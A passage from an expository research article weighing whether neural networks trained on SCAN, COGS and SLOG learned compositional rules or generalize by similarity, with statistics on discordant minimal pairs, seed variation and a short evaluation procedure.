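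If the 2019 error chart pools several seeds, symmetry makes the error rates for "walk", "look" and "run" roughly equal, whatever the networks learned. The same holds for "left" and "right", which are also interchangeable in the jump split. The chart's flat profile is therefore informative only where it compares words that are not interchangeable, such as "twice", "thrice", "opposite", "around", "and" and "after".

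The argument does not cover "walk" and "jump", which are not equivalent in the jump split. It also fails if a researcher uses the same random sample of training commands for every seed. That sample might contain more commands with "walk" than with "run", and the imbalance would favour "walk" in all runs. Drawing a new sample for each seed restores the symmetry.

Even where the argument holds, it applies to the collection of training runs, not to each network. In a single training run, a network may fail far more often on "run" than on "walk" because of the starting vector for "run". Its errors would then peak at "run" even though SCAN has no special rule for that verb.

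### Pitfalls

Average error rates can be similar across words even when the failures follow a strict rule. For example, a network might fail whenever it has to carry out a phrase with "jump" before a phrase without it. It would fail "jump twice and walk" and "walk after jump twice", but translate "walk and jump twice" correctly. It would get 3,402 test commands wrong, or 44 per cent. The error rate would be 50 per cent for each of the other four verbs and about 44 per cent for every remaining word, so the chart would look almost flat. Even a table of all two-word combinations would not show the pattern, because the pattern depends on order. The minimal-pair count would show it, because no walk–run pair would be discordant. The 45 errors that Lake and Baroni found on the turn-left split are a real example of failures tied to phrases rather than to single words.

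To estimate how common discordance is, a researcher needs to check all the pairs or a random sample, rather than a few chosen examples. If only 1 per cent of the 1,764 walk–run pairs were discordant, there would still be about 18 to choose from. In SCAN, checking every pair takes almost no extra work, because the network has to translate the whole test set anyway.

The number of seeds limits what one can say about causes. A single seed provides 1,764 comparisons between "walk" and "run", but they all share the same two starting vectors, so they amount to one sample of whether training happens to favour "walk". To test for a lasting preference, one can take a fixed pair and count, over many seeds, how often only the "walk" member succeeds and how often only the "run" member does. Under the symmetry argument, each of these discordant results is equally likely to favour either word. Five such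 results would all go the same way by chance one time in sixteen, so the five seeds of the 2019 experiment were too few to settle the question. Six would all go the same way about 3 per cent of the time. At a discordance rate of 43 per cent, obtaining six discordant results takes about 14 seeds on average.

The two members of a pair can also differ in ways unrelated to rules. In SCAN, every word is a single input symbol, and "walk" and "run" lead to outputs of equal length. Swapping "walk" for "turn" would change the output length, since "walk left" produces two actions and "turn left" only one. With language models, the inputs can also differ in length because of tokenization, which splits text into the pieces a model processes. A common verb may be one piece, while an invented verb may be three.

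In ordinary text, "walk" and "run" appear in different contexts and at different frequencies, so the symmetry argument does not apply to a model trained on it. A discordant pair may occur because the model is more familiar with one word than the other. Randomly assigning words to roles and using many different words keeps such differences from systematically biasing the comparison.

Finally, many language models choose their outputs partly at random, so the same input can succeed once and fail the next time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from having tested one set of questions rather than another. The two add up:

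total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

Averaging over repeated answers shrinks the prediction variance but not the data variance. Across many benchmarks, Wang found that the prediction variance is usually larger than the data variance when comparing two models on the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, combining paired comparisons with averaging reduced the smallest detectable difference between models from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

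Prediction noise affects a minimal-pair test, which compares one model on two inputs, just as it affects a comparison of two models on one input. If a model translates each member of a pair correctly 70 per cent of the time, a single run of each will give one correct and one wrong translation with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 per cent, even though the model treats them alike. Independent errors would produce almost the same rate in the convolutional network of 2019, but for a different reason.

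Running the same command twice provides a control. If the "walk" and "run" versions of a command disagree no more often than two runs of the same version, changing the verb had no detectable effect. Fixing the random seed makes outputs repeatable but doesn't remove the effect of chance, because each output is still one arbitrary draw. Averages also need many runs, because a success rate of 70 per cent after ten runs still has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

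### A short procedure

1. Choose two words and check that exchanging them, together with their outputs, leaves the training set unchanged. For a model trained on ordinary text, where no two words pass this check, use many words and assign them to roles at random.
2. List every pair in the test set before looking at any results. Check that both members have the same number of input pieces and the same output length.
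3. Write down the error rate for each word and the discordance rate that each hypothesis predicts. For a single missing rule the discordance rate is zero, and for independent errors it is 2e(1 − e).
4. Train at least 15 to 20 networks with different seeds, and draw a new training sample for each. If the outputs are random, run every input several times and measure how often identical inputs disagree.
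5. Break errors down by word, by combination of words and by the order of the phrases, separately for each seed.
6. Report the discordance rate for each seed over all pairs, beside the accuracy. Compare the outputs as well as the scores, since two wrong answers may differ.
7. Over all seeds, check whether one member of a pair fails more often than the other. If it does although the training data are symmetric, look for an error in the setup, such as a training sample shared by all runs.

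## The view that the networks learned no rules

A missing rule cannot explain why a network succeeds with "walk" and fails with "run". A year before the convolutional results, Lake and Baroni had suggested that sequence networks do not extract rules. On this view, a network generalizes by similarity, so it does well on new commands that closely resemble training commands and badly on those that do not. A rule such as "X twice", by contrast, applies to every X, however little it resembles the verbs the learner has seen with "twice".

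### Generalizing from familiar parts

Lake and Baroni reduced the number of different training commands in the random split but kept training at 100,000 steps. When trained on 1 per cent of SCAN, about 210 commands, their LSTM translated about 5 per cent of the remaining commands correctly. Its accuracy rose to 54 per cent when it was trained on 2 per cent of SCAN, and to about 93 per cent when it was trained on 4 per cent.

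They had a simpler explanation for this than rule learning from very little data. Nearly all test commands are conjunctions, and in the 2 per cent condition every half that the test required had occurred in training, eight times on average. The network only had to recombine familiar halves, which they called a "mix-and-match" strategy. But in the 1 per cent condition, all but one of the required halves had occurred in training, four times on average, and the network still failed 95 per cent of the test. How often each half occurred in training evidently mattered a great deal, as one would expect if the network was accumulating evidence about particular phrases.

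The jump and turn-left splits remove the familiar pieces. The best recurrent network averaged 90.3 per cent on turn-left and 1.2 per cent on jump. The LSTM that did best across all experiments scored 90.0 and 0.08 per cent respectively. In its median run on the jump split, it got two commands right, "jump and run opposite right" and "jump and walk around left thrice". Both begin with a plain jump, which was all it had learned to do with the word.

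Lake and Baroni also tried a small version of this test in English–French translation. They added 1,000 copies of "I am daxy" ("je suis daxiste") to the training data and asked the network to translate eight new sentences, such as "you are daxy" and "he is not daxy". The network got one right. It got all eight right when "daxy" was replaced with "tired", which occurred in 80 different constructions in training.

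### The isolation of "jump"

Lake and Baroni compared the LSTM encoder's final vectors for different commands by their cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The table gives the three training commands closest to each of four example commands, after training on the jump split.

| Command | Closest training commands (cosine) |
|---|---|
| run | look (0.73); walk (0.65); walk after run (0.55) |
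| jump | run (0.15); walk (0.13); turn right (0.12) |
| run twice | look twice (0.72); run twice and look opposite right thrice (0.65); run twice and run right twice (0.64) |
| jump twice | walk and walk (0.19); run and walk (0.16); walk opposite right and walk (0.12) |

In the network's representations, "run" is close to the other verbs, and "run twice" is close to other commands with "twice". The two nearest neighbours of "jump" are the right ones, but the similarity is so weak that what the network has learned about "run twice" hardly carries over to "jump twice". When the training data contained "jump" in as many combinations as the other verbs, its neighbours looked like those of "run".

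This fits the similarity view well, but it comes from a single run of a network that failed almost every jump command. It does not explain a network that can jump after "walk" but not after "run". Training can leave accidental differences between distributionally equivalent words, which may be relevant to that case. In this training set, "look" and "walk" are distributionally equivalent, yet "run" is closer to "look" (0.73) than to "walk" (0.65).

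### What similarity alone can do

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, make the idea of a similarity-based learner exact. They study kernel models, which respond to a new input x by comparing it with every training example xᵢ:

f(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ).

K measures the similarity of two inputs, and learning sets the weights aᵢ. In their setting, that similarity depends only on how many parts the inputs share. They prove that the response to a new combination is then a sum, with one term for each part and each smaller combination of parts that occurred in training.

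Their theory covers single numerical outputs, so applying it to SCAN requires assuming that the learner scores the possible actions separately at each position of the output. In the jump split's training set, JUMP occurs only as the first action, in the translation of the bare command, so nothing in training teaches the learner to produce it at any later position. The learner can therefore succeed only on commands whose translations have JUMP at the start and nowhere else. These are "jump and Y" and "Y after jump", where Y is any of the 81 phrases without "jump", for a total of 162 of the 7,706 test commands, or 2.1 per cent. (This figure, like the other predictions in this section, is an original calculation from the SCAN grammar, not a published result.) The best recurrent score, 1.2 per cent, is just below this limit, and the two commands that the LSTM got right in its median run are both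 among the 162. Recurrent decoders use the same weights at every position, however, so the agreement may be partly luck.

The convolutional network of 2019 scored 69.2 per cent, producing JUMP correctly in thousands of commands where a learner with fixed similarities could not. If similarity explains this success, the network must have learned the similarity itself and come to represent "jump" as something like "walk". That weakens the contrast between similarity and rules, because a network that represented all verbs of a type as perfectly alike when interpreting "twice" would behave exactly as if it had the rule.

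### Learning "jump" by degrees

Lake and Baroni anticipated the objection that Loula and colleagues later raised to the jump split, and added a few composed "jump" commands to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining composed "jump" commands rose to 38.3 per cent with 8 added, 77.8 per cent with 16 and 88.4 per cent with 32.

Lake and Baroni took the gradual rise as evidence against rules. A learner that has the rule for "twice" and knows what "jump" means needs at most a hint that "jump" combines like the other verbs, so eight examples should work as well as 32. They therefore expected a systematic learner to show "all-or-nothing" behaviour.

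However, some rule-based learners also improve gradually. For example, a learner could apply "and" and "after" perfectly but store every phrase with "jump" as a whole, like an idiom. SCAN has 21 such phrases, and "jump", "jump twice" and "jump around left thrice" would each be a separate entry. The learner knows the bare word from the start and learns the other 20 phrases as it encounters them. If the extra commands are a random sample, its expected accuracy is easy to calculate.

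| Composed "jump" commands in training | Recurrent network (%) | Learner that stores phrases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 38.3 | 36 |
| 16 | 77.8 | 57 |
| 32 | 88.4 | 82 |

The phrase-storing learner is fully symbolic, and its curve is about as gradual as the network's, so the gradual rise does not show that a network has no rules. It is evidence against a network having the general rule for "twice" and applying it to "jump" from the beginning. The 21-point gap at 16 examples suggests that the network was translating many "jump" phrases it had never seen, and so had learned something more general than a list of phrases.

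The averages could also hide all-or-nothing learning. Each figure is a mean over five runs, and a mean of 77.8 could come from four runs near 97 per cent and one near zero. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found this kind of pattern in small transformers trained to add numbers, with hundreds of seeds for each network size. On sums longer than those in training, many sizes produced one cluster of good runs and one of bad runs. As the networks grew, the average improved smoothly because more runs fell in the good cluster. The runs of the 2019 convolutional network varied too little for such a mixture, so the individual runs were partly right.

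There is better evidence that a learner without rules would improve gradually. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, built tasks in which there was almost nothing to learn except patterns. A typical input has three symbols. One random table turns the first two into a hidden intermediate symbol, and a second random table combines that with the third to give the answer. If two pairs of opening symbols have led to the same answers in training whenever the third symbol was the same, a network can generalize by treating the pairs as interchangeable.

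They counted the shared contexts that supported each such substitution. With 50 symbols and 10,000 training examples, a GPT-2-style transformer learned well-supported test items quickly and poorly supported ones late or not at all. Its accuracy on items that no chain of substitutions could reach stayed at chance, about 2 per cent, however long it trained. Its internal vectors for interchangeable pairs also clustered more tightly when the evidence was stronger. The pattern closely resembles that of "jump", which networks handle poorly when it appears in isolation and better as it shares more contexts with other words. The comparison is only an analogy, because "jump" and "walk" call for different actions and are never interchangeable in Chang and colleagues' sense.

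### The turn-left errors

The LSTM made 45 errors on the turn-left split, all in conjunctions with plain "turn left" or "turn left thrice". Although these errors are not scattered, they are stronger evidence that the network learned no rules than the flat error chart of 2019. The network translated both phrases correctly on their own, and it also translated "turn left thrice and turn left" correctly.

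The test set has 808 conjunctions with at least one of these phrases, and the network failed 45 of them, or 5.6 per cent. It failed none of the 398 conjunctions that have "turn left twice" but neither of these phrases. If the errors were spread at random over the test set, about 15 would fall in this second group. The chance of none falling there is roughly one in a hundred million, so the clustering is real even allowing for the fact that Lake and Baroni noticed it only after reading the errors.

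No plausible set of missing rules explains this. A network without the rule for "thrice" would fail on "turn left thrice" even when that command appears by itself. A network that could not join "turn left" to another phrase would fail all 406 conjunctions that contain it, but this network failed only 22. Random slips don't explain the errors either. "Turn left", "turn left twice" and "turn left thrice" need one, two and three actions, so slips should become steadily more common from the first command to the third. This network had trouble with the first and third but not the second.

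The finding that the errors do not follow the grammar is therefore separate from the finding that they are evenly scattered. The turn-left errors support only the first. Dessì and Baroni reported both for their convolutional network, but only the first is evidence against the network having learned rules, because a rule-following system with an unreliable output would also produce evenly scattered errors.

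Failures can cluster around particular phrases and still be scattered within the cluster. About 94 per cent of the conjunctions with the two troublesome phrases came out right, so something about the other half of the command must also have mattered. Lake and Baroni do not list the 45 commands. Comparing results on minimal pairs such as "jump right and turn left" and "walk right and turn left" would show whether the failures were scattered within the cluster.

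The cluster also comes from a single run, which Lake and Baroni chose because its accuracy was the median of five. That run made 45 errors on 1,208 commands, an accuracy of 96.3 per cent, while the five runs averaged 90.0 per cent. The two weakest runs must therefore have averaged below 81 per cent, with several hundred errors between them. Those errors may or may not have followed the same pattern.

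### Productive without being compositional

A system is productive if it can handle an unlimited range of new expressions, and linguists usually explain human productivity by compositional rules. Baroni drew on the SCAN results to argue more broadly that a system can be productive without such rules, and that neural networks may be an example. They generalize in what he called a "fuzzy, similarity-based way", which works well most of the time.

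He gave two parallels. The linguist Charles Hockett had imagined an early stage of language in which speakers made new expressions by blending whole utterances inconsistently, without dividing them into parts. The other came from an experiment by Jacob Andreas, in which one network described objects to another in a code that the two developed in training. Some codes were barely compositional but worked as well for new objects as more compositional codes did.

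Human language is also unsystematic in places. Baroni mentions irregular inflection, where patterns spread between similar words. English speakers who know "fling" and "flung" will sometimes turn the invented verb "spling" into "splung", though no rule requires it. He hoped that networks might help linguists understand such half-regular patterns.

Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, go further and question whether natural language rests on rules. They propose that it rests instead on a large network of constructions, which are learned patterns with slots that are sensitive to context, frequency and similarity. Lake and Baroni's paper opens with the example of a person who learns the verb "dax" and immediately understands "dax twice". Weissweiler and colleagues answer that "twice" is less regular than this in English. To "think twice" is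 to hesitate, "going twice" suggests an auction, and "work twice" sounds incomplete without "as hard". A model that departs from the rule may therefore be more like a human speaker than one that follows it.

This is a fair criticism of using rule-based tests to judge language models, but it does little to excuse the errors on SCAN. Weissweiler and colleagues accept that the rule was appropriate in that narrow domain, where "twice" has no idioms or exceptions. The irregularities of English are also conventions that its speakers share, and no shared convention allows jumping left after walking but not after running. Because the training data is symmetric between the two, another training run is just as likely to produce the opposite preference.

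Evidence that networks generalize by analogy comes from word formation. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) studied how the language model GPT-J turns invented adjectives into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness". They fitted a rule-based model and an analogical model, which compares each word with stored examples, to GPT-J's training text. For regular classes, such as adjectives in "-able" and "-ish", the two models made identical predictions and matched GPT-J equally well. Their predictions differed only for classes where English varies between the two endings. For adjectives in "-ous", the best analogical model agreed with GPT-J on 70.3 per cent of cases and the best rule-based model on 65.7. For "-ive", the figures were 68.8 and 66.2, a difference that was not statistically significant.

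Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) reached a similar conclusion about category learning in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*. Using a test adapted from cognitive psychology, they found that standard neural networks relied more on stored examples than on rules. Such comparisons are difficult on SCAN for the same reason as on the regular adjectives. SCAN is regular throughout, so a good analogical learner and a rule-follower give the same answers wherever both succeed, and only their failures can distinguish them.

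### From scattered errors to "no rules"

On this view, discordant pairs show that the network was not using a rule, because a rule would treat "walk" and "run" alike and the network did not. But similarity does not predict discordant pairs either. In the kernel models of Lippl and Stachenfeld, similarity depends only on the number of shared parts, which stays the same when "walk" and "run" are exchanged everywhere. The exchange also leaves the jump training set unchanged, so a kernel model trained on all of it would be swap-invariant and produce no discordant walk–run pairs.

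Either account has to include some accident, such as starting weights that happen to place "walk" closer than "run" to "jump". Supporters of the similarity view can plausibly say that such accidents matter more in a system that depends on learned resemblances throughout. But unless they measure the resemblances first and then predict which commands will fail, their view can fit almost any pattern of errors.

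A network may also learn a rule and still be influenced by particular examples. Lippl and Stachenfeld describe a "memorization leak" in models that have extracted the correct rule. In a task where the answer is the sum of two hidden values, one for each part of the input, the model learns a value for each part but also stores a correction for each pair in its training data. The correction supplies part of the answer. A new pair has no stored correction, so the model's response falls short of the correct sum. They found the same effect in deep convolutional networks and vision transformers. In a task like SCAN, where the decoder must pick one action at each step, such a shortfall could change some choices and not others. The resulting errors would look unsystematic even though the network relied mostly on the rule.

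Baroni reported evidence against a simple "no rules" reading. Gulordava and colleagues had tested a recurrent language model on nonsense sentences in which a verb had to agree with a distant noun. The model preferred the correct form well above chance in four languages, and in Italian it scored 85.5 per cent, compared with 88.4 for people. Other researchers then found that a few units carried the grammatical number and that switching them off lowered accuracy towards chance. Baroni took this as a sign of genuine grammatical processing, even though the network was of much the same type as those that failed on "jump".

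The most direct challenge comes from looking inside networks for symbolic structure. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether a network's vectors have the form that Smolensky proposed in the original debate. Each word, or filler, has a vector f, and each position, or role, has a vector r. Multiplying every number in one by every number in the other binds the two together, and the whole structure is the sum of these products after a linear transformation:

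W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

They fitted this equation to the vectors of a trained network, replaced the network's own vectors with the equation's output, and checked whether the rest of the network still gave the right answers. It largely did, both in small networks that manipulated lists and in seven large language models. They could also edit the structure. After they moved "clever" from one role to another, a model that had read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

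In a direct test of systematicity, they fitted the equation on sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and the equation still predicted the model's vectors for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject. The language model had presumably seen the word as a subject many times in training, so, unlike in a jump split, the combination was not new to the model. The result does show that the model combined "scientist" with the subject role in the same way as other words, and had not stored "scientist as subject" as a separate item.

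These results make it hard to claim that neural networks in general work without anything like symbols. They are weaker evidence about the networks that failed on SCAN, because the recurrent networks in McCoy and colleagues' main example reversed lists with 100 per cent accuracy. A network that is right 69 per cent of the time may have the same structure in a noisier form, only for some words, or not at all. And even if a vector records which word fills which role, the decoder may not apply the same operation to every word.

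## The view that the networks learned some rules, or rules of narrow scope

The flat error rates from 2019 are evidence against the idea that a network lacks the rule for a single word. They are still consistent with a rule for a whole phrase pattern, or a rule that works only in some positions or up to a certain length. Several other experiments have found gaps of this kind.

### Rules for whole templates

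Loula and colleagues divided SCAN's phrases into 12 templates. One is "V around right", where V stands for "walk", "look", "run" or "jump". The around-right split withholds this template completely. They also trained the same LSTM on three other splits, with five runs for each. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Withheld from training | Examples that remained in training | Accuracy |
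|---|---|---|
| jump around right | walk around right, jump around left | 98.4 (0.5) |
| V opposite right | jump opposite left, walk right | 47.6 (17.7) |
| V right | jump left, walk around right | 23.5 (8.1) |
| V around right | jump around left, walk right | 2.5 (2.7) |

To find out why the top and bottom rows differ, they fixed the test set at the 1,173 commands that contain "jump around right" and varied how many other verbs filled the template in training. One other verb was enough for near-perfect accuracy.

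The LSTM therefore seems to have learned one rule for the whole template, with an open slot for the verb, rather than separate rules for "around" and "right". To apply such a rule to a new verb, a learner must have seen the template with at least one verb and must recognise the new word as a verb. The around-right split removes the template from training, and the jump split removes the evidence that "jump" is a verb. The LSTM failed on both splits and succeeded when it had both kinds of evidence. These results support the missing-rule hypothesis, provided that the rules are templates.

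The middle rows fit less well. A network with only template rules would score zero whenever the template was missing from training, yet this one translated nearly half of the "opposite right" commands, so it must have carried over something from "left" to "right". Loula and colleagues also added individual commands with one verb in the template, and accuracy on "jump around right" reached about 70 per cent after 64 commands and peaked only at 512. They concluded that the network was "accumulating evidence for some specific cases". A learner that stores a template as a unit should not need hundreds of examples, although a gradual rise in average accuracy does not exclude a rule.

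Their counterexample, in which the LSTM translated "jump right after walk around right" correctly but failed on "walk around right", comes from the bottom row, where the network got only about 110 of 4,476 commands right. It is therefore weak evidence about the templates the network did learn, but it is still hard to explain with any rule. Because "after" reverses the order, both outputs begin with the same eight actions, and the network produced them correctly only when more actions followed.

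The convolutional network of 2019 is harder to explain on this view. It was also never trained on "V around right", so a template rule does not predict any of its 56.7 per cent accuracy. A template with an open verb slot also cannot explain why the network succeeded on "run around right" but failed on "walk around right".

### New words and new structures

Failures cluster more clearly in *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020), a test closer to English in which networks learn to translate sentences into logical formulas. "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁), meaning that something is a cat and is the agent of a smiling event. The training set has 24,155 examples and 21 deliberate gaps, each tested with 1,000 sentences.

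Eighteen of the gaps are lexical: the test puts a familiar word in a familiar structure where it never appeared in training. For instance, "hedgehog" occurs in training only as a subject, and the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog". The other three gaps are structural. In one, prepositional phrases modify only objects in training, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but modify subjects in the test, as in "The cake on the table burned". The other two involve deeper nesting than the two levels in training.

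All the networks scored between 96 and 99 per cent on ordinary new sentences. On the gaps, transformers averaged 35 per cent over five seeds and unidirectional LSTMs averaged 32, each with a standard deviation of 6 points. Bidirectional LSTMs averaged 16, with a standard deviation of 8. The table gives accuracy on nine of the gaps, first with one training example for each new word and then with 100.

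| Gap | Transformer, 1 | Transformer, 100 | LSTM, 1 | LSTM, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active verb used in the passive | 99 | 99 | 48 | 100 |
| Object used as subject (common noun) | 87 | 86 | 51 | 97 |
| Object used as subject (name) | 45 | 81 | 4 | 32 |
| Subject used as object (common noun) | 31 | 86 | 18 | 91 |
| Isolated noun used as subject (common noun) | 17 | 83 | 3 | 0 |
| Isolated verb used as infinitive | 0 | 89 | 7 | 21 |
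| Prepositional phrase on subject | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deeper nesting of clauses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deeper nesting of prepositional phrases | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

With the extra examples, the transformer's average over all 18 lexical gaps rises from 41 to 73 per cent, but its structural scores stay at zero. *COGS* explains the distinction in terms of rules. A learner could acquire the general rule that any noun phrase can take a prepositional phrase, or a narrower rule that only objects can. Both rules fit the training data, and the networks behaved as if they had learned the narrower one. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes handling the lexical gaps as "learning how to fill fixed templates", which Loula and colleagues' LSTM did well.

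The failures on lexical gaps, however, look less like missing rules. Accuracy ranged from 0 to 99 per cent across these gaps, and on most of them it varied greatly from seed to seed. The transformer generalized from object to subject 87 per cent of the time for a common noun but only 45 per cent for a name. Both cases require the same generalization, but each figure rests on a single word ("cockroach" and "Charlie"), so the difference could come from either the word or its type.

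The wrong outputs also help to show whether a network lacks a rule or fails on a particular word. On the passive, the LSTM made 2,591 errors over five seeds, and only seven had the wrong structure. In many of the others it inserted the wrong verb, such as "inflate" for "bless". It had evidently learned how to form the passive but could not reliably use the new verb in it. The transformer made only 49 errors, but 39 had the wrong structure, so a network that makes more errors can still have learned the rule better.

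### Seventeen structural tests

*SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) extended the structural part of *COGS* to 17 cases. It tested a transformer trained from scratch, two pretrained language models (T5 and LLaMA) trained further on the task, and AM-Parser, in which a neural network assigns a type to each word and hand-written rules combine the types. The table gives mean percentage accuracy over five seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

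| Test case | Transformer | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases nested 3 deep | 98.7 (0.8) | 93.1 (1.9) | 98.9 (0.6) | 100.0 (0.0) |
| Prepositional phrases nested 5–12 deep | 13.1 (1.5) | 16.6 (1.0) | 20.6 (1.0) | 100.0 (0.0) |
| Prepositional phrase on indirect object | 42.5 (2.2) | 53.8 (1.4) | 71.2 (4.2) | 90.4 (8.1) |
| Prepositional phrase on subject | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.8 (0.5) | 28.9 (3.5) | 57.6 (8.1) |
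| Relative clause on subject | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.2 (0.2) | 29.5 (3.4) | 55.8 (8.4) |
| "What did Emma give to the cat?" | 16.0 (12.0) | 98.5 (0.9) | 8.6 (5.7) | 29.4 (33.5) |
| "Who did Noah give the cake to?" | 42.4 (13.5) | 0.4 (0.7) | 73.5 (18.4) | 41.4 (42.4) |
| All 17 cases | 27.1 (2.0) | 40.6 (1.0) | 40.1 (1.8) | 70.8 (4.3) |

T5 and LLaMA have almost the same total score but opposite results on the two kinds of question. A narrow rule explains both of T5's results. In 94.6 per cent of the questions like "Who did Noah give the cake to?", T5 treated the question word as the thing given, a pattern from its training. The same rule produces the right answer to "What did Emma give to the cat?".

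Li and colleagues also found that the networks trained without built-in structure behaved as if they attached prepositional phrases to the noun directly after the verb. This accounts for some of T5's scores. T5 got 97.5 per cent of sentences like "A fish was given to a cat on the mat" right, because "a cat" is the only noun phrase between the verb and "on the mat". It got 50.5 per cent right on sentences like "Emma gave a fish to a cat on the mat", where the rule wrongly puts the fish on the mat.

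But the rule should also work for "Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish", where T5 scored 9.7 per cent. Li and colleagues explain this by a second tendency, to link verbs with nearby nouns. Even the 50.5 per cent is too high for a network that always follows the attachment rule. Two partial rules for a handful of constructions are still a useful description, but each added rule makes the account easier to fit to any result.

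AM-Parser's scores on object questions ranged from 0 to 80 per cent depending on the seed, although its combination rules never change. The network that supplies the input to those rules had to predict word types that were rare in training. Large differences between seeds therefore do not show that a system has no rules.

The zero scores on structural tests may also overstate what the networks failed to learn. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that incidental details of the logical notation strongly affect scores on *COGS*. In one revised notation, a transformer averaged 19.7 per cent over 20 runs on prepositional phrases attached to subjects (Bruns, 2025, *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing*). That is above zero but still far below its overall score of 88.6 per cent.

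### Newer systems

The clearest case of failures clustering by rule comes from *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026). Wei built a small network on top of BERT, a pretrained language model whose weights stayed fixed. The network reduces each word to one of 32 codes, repeatedly updates every position from its neighbours, and predicts grammatical types, from which a fixed procedure derives the formula. It scored 67.3 per cent over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 100 per cent on 11 of the 17 cases.

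The network scored 41.4 per cent on questions with modified nouns. When Wei sorted the 1,000 test sentences into ten groups by the role of the question word, the voice of the verb and the presence of a relative clause, the network had got every sentence right in six groups and every sentence wrong in the other four. "Who cleaned a cake beside a car?" belongs to a successful group and "What did a mouse award to a girl?" to a failing one. On relative clauses with subjects, where the network scored 4.7 per cent, each group was again either all right or all wrong. Two causes accounted for all 5,539 failures: questions about an object of an active verb, and modifiers to the left of the verb.

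Two sentences from the same group always succeed or fail together, so they never form a discordant pair. Unlike the 2019 errors, this is the pattern a missing rule should produce. The network's design probably contributes to it, because 32 codes leave little room to treat two words of the same type differently. Wei also trained the network directly on grammatical types, so it is less surprising that its failures follow them.

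Wei chose the groups after seeing the results, but that could not by itself explain why 2,000 sentences divide so cleanly into 18 ordinary grammatical groups. Wei's explanation for the failures is less certain than the pattern itself, because it attributes them to a training set with no questions or relative clauses, and Li and colleagues report including both.

Structural gaps have narrowed mainly in systems with built-in grammar. Two versions of the training method in *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) improved T5 by 8 and 14 points on clauses embedded at least five deep in the middle of other clauses. In *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026), Wei combined a stronger pretrained encoder with a hand-written grammar that distinguishes left from right and reached 90.7 per cent on the 17 cases.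 But accuracy was 52.0 per cent on relative clauses with subjects and 64.8 per cent on deeply nested clauses, where the standard deviation across seeds was 26.3 points. Bruns notes that Lake and Baroni's 2023 meta-trained network shows the same division on *COGS*, scoring over 99 per cent on lexical gaps and zero on structural ones.

### Testing abilities separately

A network may also learn one part of what a rule requires but not another. Hupkes and colleagues tested these parts separately with a language of string operations. "Reverse A B C" gives C B A, "echo A B C" repeats the last letter to give A B C C, and operations can be nested. The table gives averages over three runs, in per cent.

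| Test | LSTM | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary test items | 79 | 85 | 92 |
| Accuracy on new pairs of operations | 53 | 56 | 72 |
| Same output after swapping equivalent synonyms | 80 | 95 | 98 |
| Same output after swapping a synonym seen only in simple inputs | 60 | 58 | 90 |
| Same output when computed in steps | 46 | 59 | 54 |
| Peak rate of applying a rule to exceptions | 68 | 79 | 88 |

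The substitution test used invented synonyms for four operations. When the two words were distributionally equivalent, the convolutional network gave the same output for 95 per cent of input pairs. If its accuracy was about 85 per cent here too, both outputs could be correct in at most that share of pairs, so it must have given the same wrong output in at least 10 per cent. That would mean at least two-thirds of its errors stayed the same when the words were swapped.

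The same type of network produced the discordant pairs of 2019. But synonyms can have almost identical vectors because they require the same outputs, while "walk" and "run" need distinct ones. When a synonym appeared only in simple inputs, much as "jump" does in the jump split, few wrong outputs stayed the same after one synonym replaced the other. Among pairs with at least one wrong answer, the outputs matched 14 per cent of the time for the LSTM, 9 per cent for the convolutional network and 34 per cent for the transformer.

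Hupkes and colleagues tested local composition, meaning whether a network works through nested operations one at a time. They had the network compute the innermost operation, put the result back into the input, and continue. The final answer often differed from the one the network gave when it received the whole input at once. The convolutional network did best on this test, but the transformer did best with synonyms, so neither is simply "more compositional".

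Hupkes and colleagues tested for overgeneralization by changing the correct answers for a few combinations of operations in training and checking whether networks still gave the regular answer. At its peak, the transformer did so for 88 per cent of the exceptions. They take this as evidence of a learned rule, because the training data contradict the regular answer. The result is weaker evidence against the similarity view, because a learner that follows the nearest examples would also give the regular answer when almost all of those examples are regular.

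Many of the failures in the step-by-step test involved strings longer than five letters, the maximum that any operation had received in training. A network might handle "reverse echo A B C D E" but fail on "reverse A B C D E E", although the answers are identical. Hupkes and colleagues reasoned that a network with a separate version of each operation for each length should fail abruptly at six letters, while one with a general operation should decline gradually. The LSTM's accuracy fell straight to zero. The transformer kept some accuracy up to nine letters, and the convolutional network gave some correct answers at 12 or 13. This further experiment thus confirmed that the LSTM's rule was narrow.

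### How narrow a rule can be

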